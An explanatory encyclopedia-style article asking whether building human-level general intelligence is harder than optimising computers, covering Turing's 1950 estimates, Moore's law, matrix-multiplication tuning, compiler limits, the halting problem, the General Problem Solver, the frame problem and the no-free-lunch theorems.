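# Is designing human-level intelligence harder than improving existing computers?

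## The question and the terms it needs

Whether designing human-level intelligence is harder than improving existing computers is an open question in artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to make machines do what otherwise takes a human mind. Engineers have made computers faster and cheaper for about eighty years. Some writers expect this work to eventually produce a machine that thinks as widely as a person, while others think that will also require discoveries that faster machines cannot supply. The dispute is about as old as the digital computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing took a position on it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when only a few digital computers were running.

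### Three tasks

Discussions of the question often run three tasks together: improving a computer, building a general intelligence, and building a machine that can design one.

Here, optimising a computer means making a given chip or program do the same specified job with less time, energy or money. A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough to check a proposed design against it. For example, a phone might take four seconds to find the quickest way to the station, while next year's phone finds the same route in two seconds and uses less of the battery. The makers didn't have to decide again what a good route is, because they already had a specification, and anyone can compare the new phone's answer with the old one's.

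Human-level general intelligence is the ability to learn and solve the range of intellectual problems that people can, including unfamiliar ones. For example, a temporary worker might arrive at a small office on Monday knowing nothing about the business. By Friday she is answering customers' letters, has found a mistake in the accounts, and has worked out from a bad manual why the printer jams. Nobody could have listed these problems in advance. Running a route-finding program a thousand times faster would not give it this ability, because it could still only find routes.

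Now suppose the owner of the office asks her to design a machine that could replace her. She cannot do it, and neither can anyone else in the building. Ordinary adults have human-level general intelligence, yet no adult working alone has designed a machine that has it. So a machine could match a person at everyday intellectual work and still be unable to design another such machine. It is also conceivable that a machine without general intelligence might produce one through blind search, just as natural selection, which has no mind, produced human minds.

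Evidence about one of these tasks does not carry over to another without further argument. For example, a program that lays out a chip better than engineers can is evidence about optimisation, but much of the disagreement is over whether it is also evidence about designing minds.

### Computers, algorithms and models

Hardware is the physical machinery of a computer, such as its chips, memory, cables and cooling. Software is the instructions and stored values that the hardware works with. Turing explained the division by comparing the machine to a human clerk, since in his day "computer" still commonly meant a person who did sums. The clerk works on paper and must follow a book of rules exactly. In the machine, a store replaces both the paper and the book. One unit carries out the individual operations, and another makes sure the instructions are followed in order. A typical instruction is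 to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The machine stores this instruction as 6809430217, where the final 17 identifies the operation. Programming means writing such instructions, though programmers now write them in languages that people can read.

Turing also pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can imitate any other machine that moves step by step between definite states. Speed aside, there is then no need to build a new machine for each new job. One can therefore ask whether building a thinking machine requires faster hardware, and separately whether it requires a program that nobody has yet written.

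An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting a result, and a program is an algorithm written out for a machine. The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of machine. Turing, illustrating a different point, mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One method tries every number from 51 upward and reaches 81 on the 31st attempt (8 + 1 = 9, and 9 × 9 = 81). A better method tries only squares, since the answer has to be one. It tries 64, which fails, and then 81, so it finds the same answer on the same hardware with two checks instead of 31.

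Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, usually counted in arithmetic operations. A chip that performs a million million operations a second supplies 10¹⁵ (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) in 1,000 seconds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the word more loosely for chips, software and data centres taken together, and note that it can also mean a rate of calculation or the chips alone.

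An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, classifications or new text. Most present models learn how to do this from examples rather than following rules that people wrote. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, such a model consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. During training, developers run examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error whenever the output is wrong. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a commission of the US Congress publishes for lawmakers and the public, lists weights among a model's "parameters", the learned numbers that determine how it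 processes inputs.

Training depends on both hardware and algorithms. People write the training algorithm, which is short compared with the system it produces, and the hardware repeats its steps many times. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at the same time.

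This way of working stretches the word "design". Unlike a bridge engineer, who can say what each part is for, the people who train a model mostly cannot say what a given weight is for. Turing anticipated this difficulty and wanted his question to cover machines that work even though their constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how, because they built them largely by experiment. He also wanted to exclude people "born in the usual manner", since parents produce a human intelligence without designing anything. On his usage, a trained model counts as built by engineers. It is less clear how far they have designed it, but an argument that machines will soon "design" better minds may need the word only in the weaker sense of building something that works.

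### Which human is the measure

The phrase "human-level" does not specify which human. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the bar at an average person and uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He judges intelligence by what a system does, whether or not it has experiences. Bengio and colleagues define "artificial general intelligence" as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This bar may be much higher than Chalmers's. The average person cannot read an X-ray, translate Hungarian or prove a theorem in topology, though other people can do one or another of these. If "human performance" means the performance of people who do each task for a living, a machine that met the definition would surpass every individual alive.

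A third meaning is the level of a whole research community. No individual makes a modern chip. Nvidia designs chips but relies on other firms, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. The most advanced factories need printing machines that, as the USCC points out, only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A machine at the level of one good engineer would add one engineer's labor to this work, while a machine at the level of the community could by definition do what the community does, including improving computers and building AI models. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine far cleverer than any person would design even cleverer machines. His argument compares the machine with individual people, although it takes whole industries to make machines.

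Copying makes the two levels harder to separate. If one program matches one person, a thousand copies of it can run at once, given enough compute. But a thousand copies of the same generalist may not amount to a laboratory, because a laboratory's members know different things and catch each other's mistakes.

### Turing's estimate of 1950

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a test. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. His figures all apply to passing for a person some of the time in a five-minute conversation, which is much easier than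 doing the range of intellectual work that people do.

He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He thought engineering would also have to advance, but was unlikely to fall short. His reasons were partly numerical, and his figures for storage show how he saw the gap. A binary digit, or bit, is a 0 or 1.

| Store | Binary digits |
|---|---|
| The Manchester computer, then in use | about 165,000 |
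| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10⁷ |
| Enough to play the imitation game | 10⁹ |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10⁹ |
| The human brain, range of estimates | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ |

The game thus needed a hundred times the storage that engineers could readily build, and about 6,000 times what the Manchester machine had. This requirement equals 125 megabytes, about a thousandth of the storage in a 128-gigabyte phone. Turing chose a figure below every estimate for the brain because he supposed that most of the brain's capacity goes to keeping visual impressions and very little to higher kinds of thinking. He still qualified the figure, saying that 10⁹ bits would be enough "at any rate against a blind man". He thought that machines probably did not need to get any faster, because their parts already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells, which he counted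 as a margin of safety.

He estimated the labour from his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. He reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With no days off, they would write 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, just about enough to fill the store he thought necessary. The calculation treats the program as a text of known length, so it counts the time needed to write it but not the time needed to work out what to write, which may be longer. His only allowance for error is the condition about the wastepaper basket. He told his readers that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his case.

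Turing thought three thousand years of labour was too much, and suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be fairly short. Experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who traced a weakness to its cause could choose a change that might fix it. He added that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil.

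Present-day training is more like this plan than like the sixty clerks. But Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that the machine would need about as much education as a human child, and he thought 1950 computers were fast enough. Current models are trained on billions of examples using halls full of chips, so neither assumption fits them.

By 2000, the date he had given, an ordinary home computer had more than 10⁹ bits of storage, but no program played the game as he had predicted. This could equally mean that programming was indeed the hard part or that he had greatly underestimated the hardware needed, since the models that now converse fluently took enormous amounts of compute to train.

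### Why forecasters ask

The answer determines what a forecaster should look at. If intelligence comes with better computers, the forecaster can date it from hardware trends by estimating how much computing a mind requires, plotting how fast computing gets cheaper, and finding the year in which that much becomes affordable. Suppose, for illustration, that the storage a given sum will buy doubles every two years. Getting from the 10⁷ that Turing considered practicable to the 10⁹ he thought necessary then takes between six and seven doublings, or about thirteen years. The weak point is the estimate of the requirement. The brain figures Turing cites differ by a factor of 100,000, which is nearly seventeen doublings and moves the date by about 33 years. The error is large, but the forecaster can quantify it.

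Forecasts of this type have been common. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, describe one made by several prominent researchers, in which cheap hardware more powerful than the brain leads to the necessary software within two decades, and so to human-level AI before 2060. Chalmers cites a failed forecast from 1996, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to predict runaway growth of machine intelligence by 2021. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing that estimate.

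If intelligence needs separate discoveries, we can't date its arrival from the hardware curve. The curve might show when a program would be affordable to run, but not whether anybody will have found the program by then. The USCC reports that Intel expects a new chip factory in Arizona, Fab 62, to be ready for production around 2028, but nobody can give a completion date for an algorithm that no one has thought of. Chalmers held in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had yet come close to the right algorithms, so he considered hardware a poor guide. He still made estimates, based on his own confidence rather than a curve. He would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

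A machine that could design intelligences would make both ways of forecasting unreliable. The records of falling prices and past discoveries come from a period when people did the research. If machines took over that work, chips might improve and algorithms might appear at a different rate, and extrapolating from the human record would no longer be a way to predict when those advances would come.

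## What improving an existing computer involves

Optimisation means making a computer do the same job using fewer resources. The job stays fixed while the design changes, anyone can measure the gain, and other people can check that the changed design still does the job.

Matrix multiplication has all three. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and most of the arithmetic in training an AI model consists of multiplying matrices. To get the number in row *i* and column *j* of the product, one multiplies each number in row *i* of the first matrix by the corresponding number in column *j* of the second and adds up the results. If the first matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the second has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top left number of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. This rule is the whole specification, so any two programs that follow it do the same job, and timing them shows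 which is better.

Checking an answer can take much less computation than finding it. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the rule takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. To test a claim that C is the product of A and B, a checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it and then A by the result, and separately multiplies C by the same column. The two answers always agree if C is right and differ at least half the time if it is wrong, so a wrong C has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds. Twenty rounds take about a billion multiplications in total.

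The check is not fully automatic, though. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits, and somebody has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Each check also covers only one answer, while the engineer wants to trust the program or chip for every input. In 1994 the American chip maker Intel had to offer replacements for its Pentium processor, which divided certain rare pairs of numbers wrongly because a built-in table lacked a few entries. The tests had missed those pairs, even though the rules of division were clear.

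### Smaller transistors, more cores, narrower chips

A processor is made of transistors, tiny electrical switches, and for decades the main way to improve one was to shrink them. If each side of a transistor gets 30 per cent shorter, its area falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on the same chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, a trend that became known as Moore's law. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, puts the doubling time at about two years, over more than fifty years. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, calls the law a techno-economic model in which the industry doubles what its electronics can do within a fixed cost, power and area. The law describes the industry's progress, so it holds only while that progress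 continues at the same rate.

Shrinking transistors used to make programs faster with no work from programmers. A smaller transistor switches faster, and as long as engineers could also lower its voltage, they could raise the clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes each second) without overheating the chip. This period ended in 2004, according to slides from an MIT programming course (2022). By then, lowering the voltage made transistors leak current even when switched off, and raising the clock speed without lowering the voltage produced more heat than a cooling system could remove. Ordinary processors have stayed at a few billion steps a second since then.

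Chip makers began putting several cores, each a complete calculating unit, on one chip. This speeds up only work that programmers can divide among the cores. If a fraction *p* of a job can run on *n* cores at once and the rest has to run in sequence, the job takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*n* of its original time. If 95 per cent of the work can be divided, 18 cores make the job 9.7 times faster. No number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster, because the other 5 per cent still takes as long as before.

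Specialised chips give up some flexibility for speed. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and interpreting instructions. A GPU applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so it spends less of that energy per calculation, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) devote much of their circuitry to multiplying matrices. Saving energy has mattered as much as saving time. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) reported that the energy efficiency of computers had doubled roughly every 18 months for six decades.

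### One multiplication in ten versions

Software can waste most of the hardware's capacity. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a matrix multiplication program in Python, a language that is easy to write and slow to run. Rewriting the program in the language C made it 47 times faster, and after further tuning it ran 62,806 times faster than the original. In *Paper notes*, Mytton interprets the example as a trade-off in which programmers accepted slow programs to spend less time writing them.

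In *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, Schardl (2023), one of Leiserson's co-authors, gives the time after each step for another run of the example. This run multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core machine, and rewriting the code in C gave a smaller speedup than in Leiserson's run.

| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 | | 1 |
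| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler's optimisations switched on | 54.63 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Loops shared among the cores | 3.04 | 18.0 | 6,921 |
| Work cut into blocks | 1.79 | 1.7 | 11,772 |
| Blocks cut into smaller blocks, repeatedly | 1.30 | 1.4 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
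| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

The job that took almost six hours ended up taking less than half a second. Some of the early gain came from using C instead of Python. Python runs through an interpreter, which works out what each instruction means every time it comes up, while a program called a compiler translates all of the C code into the processor's own instructions before the run begins.

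Reordering the loops shows how much memory access matters. The program has three nested loops, one for the rows, one for the columns and one for the pairs of numbers to multiply, and their order doesn't change the result. But a processor fetches numbers from main memory in batches of neighbours, and C stores a matrix row by row. In the original order, the innermost loop ran down a column, so it used only one number from each batch. In the better order, it runs along a row and uses them all. Swapping two lines of the program gave twice the speedup that the compiler's optimisations gave in the next step.

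Cutting the work into blocks serves the same purpose. Each matrix takes up about 134 megabytes, far more than fits into the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. The principle, according to Indiana University's *How to Apply Architectural Knowledge in Code*, is to do as many operations as possible with a number once it is in the cache. The last two steps use vector instructions, each of which handles several numbers at once. Sharing the loops among 18 cores made the program almost exactly 18 times faster, because each number in the product can be calculated without waiting for any other.

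The arithmetic stayed the same throughout, at about 137 billion multiplications and additions. The machine could in theory perform about 836 billion a second, so a perfect program using this method would need 0.16 seconds. The final version reaches about 42 per cent of the theoretical maximum, so an engineer knows that at most a factor of 2.4 is left to gain. Another 50,000-fold speed-up on the same machine is impossible with this method, and the first was possible only because experts had not already tuned the program. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* says that gains of this kind will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

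Going below 0.16 seconds on that machine would take a different algorithm. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) recounts that the ordinary rule needs eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices, and that in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven, though with more additions. Two years later Shmuel Winograd proved that six are never enough. A large matrix can be treated as four smaller ones, so the saving repeats at every level. A matrix of 4,096 rows can be halved twelve times, which would reduce the multiplications from 8¹², about 69 billion, to 7¹², about 14 billion.

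Running time may not fall as much as the number of operations. Strassen's method requires extra additions and moves more numbers around, so programmers who use it stop dividing the matrices well before the twelfth level. Chellappa, Franchetti and Püschel, in *How To Write Fast Numerical Code*, warn that straightforward programs based on the algorithm with the fewest operations often run at least ten times slower than the best achievable. Someone still has to fit a better algorithm to the machine, and may have to start again when the machine changes.

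### How little compilers add

Experts tuned that program by hand, but there are far too many programs for experts to tune them all. Compilers are supposed to do this work automatically for any program, including other compilers. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated how quickly compiler research had made programs faster. He assumed that a good compiler's optimisations make a typical program about four times faster, and that people had been working on such optimisations for about 36 years. On those figures, compiler research had doubled the speed of programs twice, or about once every 18 years. Scott, in *On Proebsting's Law*, calls this observation similar in spirit to Moore's law but altogether less optimistic.

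Hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months, the usual figure at the time, becomes about 17 million times faster in 36 years. Proebsting's estimate is rough and rests on an assumed ratio. Schardl's timings are at least consistent with it, since switching on the compiler's optimisations gained a factor of 3.3, although the compiler gained more when it later took over the vector instructions. Proebsting concluded that programming-language research might do better to concentrate on something other than optimisation, and suggested that programmers' productivity might be "a more fruitful arena" (quoted in *On Proebsting's Law*, 2022).

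*Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, lists some replies. One is that any improvement is worth having. Another is that chip designers eventually build some of the compiler writers' ideas into hardware, so some gains attributed to hardware began as software. The second reply weakens the contrast, but it could hardly close a gap of several million. A stronger reason to discount the comparison today is that, since clock speeds levelled off, new machines no longer double the speed of a single-core program every 18 months.

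Compilers gain so little partly because they must preserve the program's behavior for every possible input. If two lists of numbers might overlap in memory, a compiler cannot safely change the order of reads from one and writes to the other, even when the programmer knows that the lists never overlap. Compilers are also limited by working from the program's text, which specifies more than the job requires. In Turing's digit puzzle, a person can see that only squares are worth trying, but a compiler given the longer method will normally produce a program that still makes all 31 attempts, only faster.

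### Why there is no perfect optimiser

Better compilers will narrow the gap, but a mathematical result rules out one that always finds the fastest version of a program. Suppose a perfect optimiser could take any program and return the fastest one with the same results. For any program P that runs without input, one could write a second program, Q, that runs P, discards P's output, and then prints the digit 1. If P finishes, the fastest equivalent of Q is a program that prints 1 straight away. If P runs forever, neither Q nor any program equivalent to it prints anything. Running the optimised version of Q for the few steps it takes to print a digit would therefore reveal whether P ever finishes, which no program can determine for every P.

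Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program P, whether P will finish. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write another, D, which takes the text of any program and determines whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the program would finish and stopping if it would not. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist, and neither can the program used to write it or the perfect optimiser.

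The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no best program. For every program that performs such a task, there is another that is enormously faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Blum constructed these tasks for the proof, and nobody needs to carry them out.

Neither theorem prevents steady improvement. They leave open that a program could find the best version of many programs, or a somewhat better version of nearly all the programs people use. A complete search can work for a small enough job, but the number of possible sequences of instructions grows quickly with their length. With 100 possible instructions there are 10²⁰ sequences of ten, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Engineers, and more recently AI systems, have to guess where to look among so many possibilities, but they can measure how well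 each guess works.

### The rising cost of Moore's law

The density of transistors on chips has kept growing at about the same percentage each year, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by the number of researchers, and by this measure productivity has fallen by a factor of more than 18.

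The figures run from 1971 to 2014. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, said productivity was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year, a rate that halves it roughly every ten years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, and those that remain are deeper and shrewder.

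The economists' choice of unit is open to question. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objects that chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s and became some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds as much density as all the earlier ones put together, so it is not surprising that it takes more people than the first one did. Measured by the density added, each researcher now achieves over a million times more than in 1971. Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions. Whether the next doubling will arrive on time depends on how many people it takes, and that number has gone up by a factor of 18. But "harder" in the study's title means harder per percentage point, not that chip designers have become less effective.

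The study also shows that even well-defined work can require increasing effort. Engineers had a clear target throughout and could measure every new generation of chips, but the industry still had to multiply its effort to keep the same pace. With a clear specification, researchers can tell when they have succeeded, but the next improvement is no easier to find.

### Price today and the limits of physics

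For AI, the more useful measure is how much calculation a dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, after inflation, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent confidence interval for annual growth is 36 to 66 per cent, and the data cover 24 chips and run to the end of 2025. Performance per dollar grew only about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia. The rate looks similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar in nine years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

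Epoch takes these peak performance figures from manufacturers' specifications, and the matrix example shows how far a program can fall below the peak. Epoch also weights each operation by its number of bits, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher, although many AI models run well on shorter numbers. Performance per dollar also depends on which price is used. Google's TPU v6e offers about 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, but Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays to have it made, and the H100 at what customers pay Nvidia, including a large profit. Nvidia could improve its figure by cutting its prices, without changing the design.

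Transistors cannot keep shrinking indefinitely, because they are made of atoms. In *Computing beyond Moore's Law*, Shalf and Leland (2015) expected the machines that print chips to reach atomic scale by the mid-2020s. Silicon's crystal pattern repeats about every half a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest layers in the newest transistors are only a few nanometres thick. At that size, electrons start to leak through barriers meant to stop them. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it already has. Transistor counts can keep rising for a while after density stops increasing, since manufacturers can make larger chips or join several together, as Nvidia does with Blackwell. But each added piece of silicon costs money and gives off heat.

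The speed of light sets another limit. A chip that takes three billion steps a second completes one step in the time light travels 10 centimetres, and electrical signals are slower than light. A number sent from the far end of a 30-metre hall therefore takes at least 300 steps to reach the chip. Designers can shorten the distance or arrange the work so that chips rarely have to wait.

Energy use also has a theoretical minimum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation erased ten thousand bits, the chip would use over twenty thousand times the minimum.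 Physics therefore allows far more efficient chips, and a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's figure. But nobody knows how to build a practical machine that comes close to it, and the size of atoms or the cost of cooling will probably limit engineers first.

### Two border cases

Some improvements in AI are hard to classify. Suppose researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the compute. This is optimisation if "the same result" means the same score at predicting a fixed collection of unseen text, because the task is defined, anyone can count the compute saved, and another laboratory can repeat the training and compare scores. But two models with equal scores can still differ, whereas two correct products of the same matrices are identical. One model might be worse at arithmetic or better at Hungarian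 if the collection contains little of either. Whether the new method preserves what people wanted from the model therefore depends on how well the score represents that.

After halving the cost, the researchers will probably spend the original amount on training a larger model, hoping it can do things the old one could not. This larger model has no fixed job, because nobody has specified in advance what it should be able to do. So the same discovery can count as optimisation when a company uses it to save money and as something else when the company uses it to look for new abilities. The usual definition of algorithmic progress in AI covers both uses.

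A chip designed for one kind of AI model looks like an easier case. Once the designers have chosen the kind of model, they know which calculations the chip must perform, can measure the energy it uses per word of output, and can compare its answers with those of an ordinary GPU. By all three marks this is optimisation, and it can go further than it could on a general-purpose chip. The marks do not cover the decision to build the chip. Designing and manufacturing it takes years, and the designers are betting that researchers will still be using the same kind of model when it is ready. If somebody finds a better kind in the meantime, few people will want the chip, even though it works exactly as specified.

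## What makes general problem-solving difficult

An engineer speeding up matrix multiplication already has a rule for what counts as a right answer. A general problem-solver must also handle cases where nobody has supplied such a rule, or even listed the relevant facts. AI researchers ran into this difficulty in the 1950s, when they first tried to write a single program for every kind of problem.

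### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver in 1957 at the RAND Corporation. It uses means-ends analysis, in which the program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks in a table for an operation that reduces that type of difference. If it cannot yet apply the operation, it sets a new goal of making the operation applicable and handles that goal in the same way.

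Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, follows the program through a small logic puzzle. The program has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". If R means that it is raining, P that the bus is running and Q that the train is running, it has to turn "it is raining, and if the bus isn't running, the train is" into "the train or the bus is running, and it is raining".

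The program has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". R is on the wrong side, so the program applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". The other part still has an "if" where the target has an "or". The program tries a rule that changes connecting words, but drops it because getting the statement into the form the rule needs would be no easier than the problem it already has. Another rule turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and one more swap gives "Q or P", which matches the target.

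The trace in *General Problem Solver*, a page on a teaching site, runs to sixteen goals, although the solution applies only three rules. Newell's version had at most 16,000 words of fast storage (a word is one cell of memory), and each goal took up 100 to 150 of them, so it could hold at most about 160 goals before it had to use slower storage.

Longer problems require far more searching. If ten rules apply at every step and the solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to consider. If means-ends analysis reduces the ten choices to three, about 3.5 billion sequences remain, which a modern computer can search. But at 40 steps, three choices per step give 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sequences, so the guidance has only about doubled the length of problem the program can manage. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and faster hardware helps little. With three choices per step, a machine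 1,000 times faster can search only about six steps further ahead.

The guidance can also mislead. GPS worked on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber any missionaries on either bank. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and on the sixth, two people have to come back. A method that requires every round trip to reduce the number of people still to cross would reject this move, but every solution needs it.

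### Who formulates the problem

GPS was only partly general. Its core dealt with abstract "objects" and "operators" and contained nothing specific to logic or river-crossing puzzles. For each class of problems, people had to write what Newell calls a task environment, which listed the objects, the operators, the differences worth noticing and their order of importance, and a "table of connections" showing which operators reduce which differences. The core took up 4,700 words of storage, the task environment for logic another 2,100, and the one for the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle 900. The puzzle also needed its own routine for carrying out moves, because the format used for logic could not easily express them.

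By 1969 George Ernst and Newell had a later version working on eleven kinds of task, a real gain in generality. But in each case a person had already described the problem in terms of objects, operators and differences, which can be most of the work of solving it. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy offered a puzzle as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. Someone removes two opposite corner squares from a chessboard, and the question is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying arrangements takes a very long time. A person who thinks of the colours sees at once that they can't, because opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each. The puzzle doesn't mention colour, so the solver has to think of using it.

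Deciding which facts a program needs is even harder in an open-ended situation. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one part of this difficulty in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted a program to reason that a person can look up a telephone number and then dial it, but they had to state explicitly that the person still has the telephone after looking up the number. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write 100,000 statements about what does not change. They called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it, which solves the problem of having to write so many statements.

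The harder part is judging which facts are relevant. A temporary worker trying to find out why the printer jams has to notice that the office changed its paper supplier last week and ignore the colour of the carpet. She can't check every possibility, because a fact may matter only in combination with another, and 10,000 facts form about 50 million pairs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this problem in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to save its battery from a bomb. Its designers teach it to ignore irrelevant facts, but the bomb goes off while it is still listing the thousands of facts it has decided to ignore.

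Current AI models learn from their training examples much of what people treat as relevant, so nobody has to list it. But this works only if the learning method suits the problems, and one could hope for a method that suits all of them.

### No free lunch

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. A case with three closed boxes can be written out in full. Each box either holds a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. A method is an order in which to open the boxes, and the right-hand columns give the number of boxes opened before the first prize.

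| Box A | Box B | Box C | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B | Order B, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no prize | no prize | no prize |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each method finds a prize in the first box it opens in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one. The methods succeed in different rows, but the totals are the same. Choosing the next box based on what the earlier ones held does not help either, because half of the arrangements that are still possible have a prize in any given unopened box.

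In general, let *f* be any function from a finite set of options to a finite set of values, and let *d* be the list of values that a method has seen after trying *m* different options. For any two methods *A* and *B*,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where each sum runs over every possible *f*. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both methods. The theorem counts trials and ignores the calculation a method does between them.

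Therefore, no method can be best on all possible problems. But in the real world, some problems occur more often than others. Suppose, for example, that prizes always occur in neighbouring boxes. Only three rows of the table remain (011, 110 and 111), and a method that opens box B first succeeds on the first try in all of them, while the other two methods sometimes need a second try.

The average in the theorem consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern at all. For example, 20 yes-or-no facts have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 functions that give a yes or no for every combination. Programs of up to a million bits could describe fewer than one in 2 to the power of 48,000 of them. Nearly all the rest have no description much shorter than the complete list of answers, and nobody can learn such a function without looking at every entry.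 The problems people care about usually have patterns. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and a printer that jammed this morning will probably jam this afternoon. Wolpert and Macready concluded that people should build what they know about their problems into their methods. People have no method that is best on every problem either, so the theorem is no obstacle to human-level general intelligence, which only has to cover the problems that people can solve.

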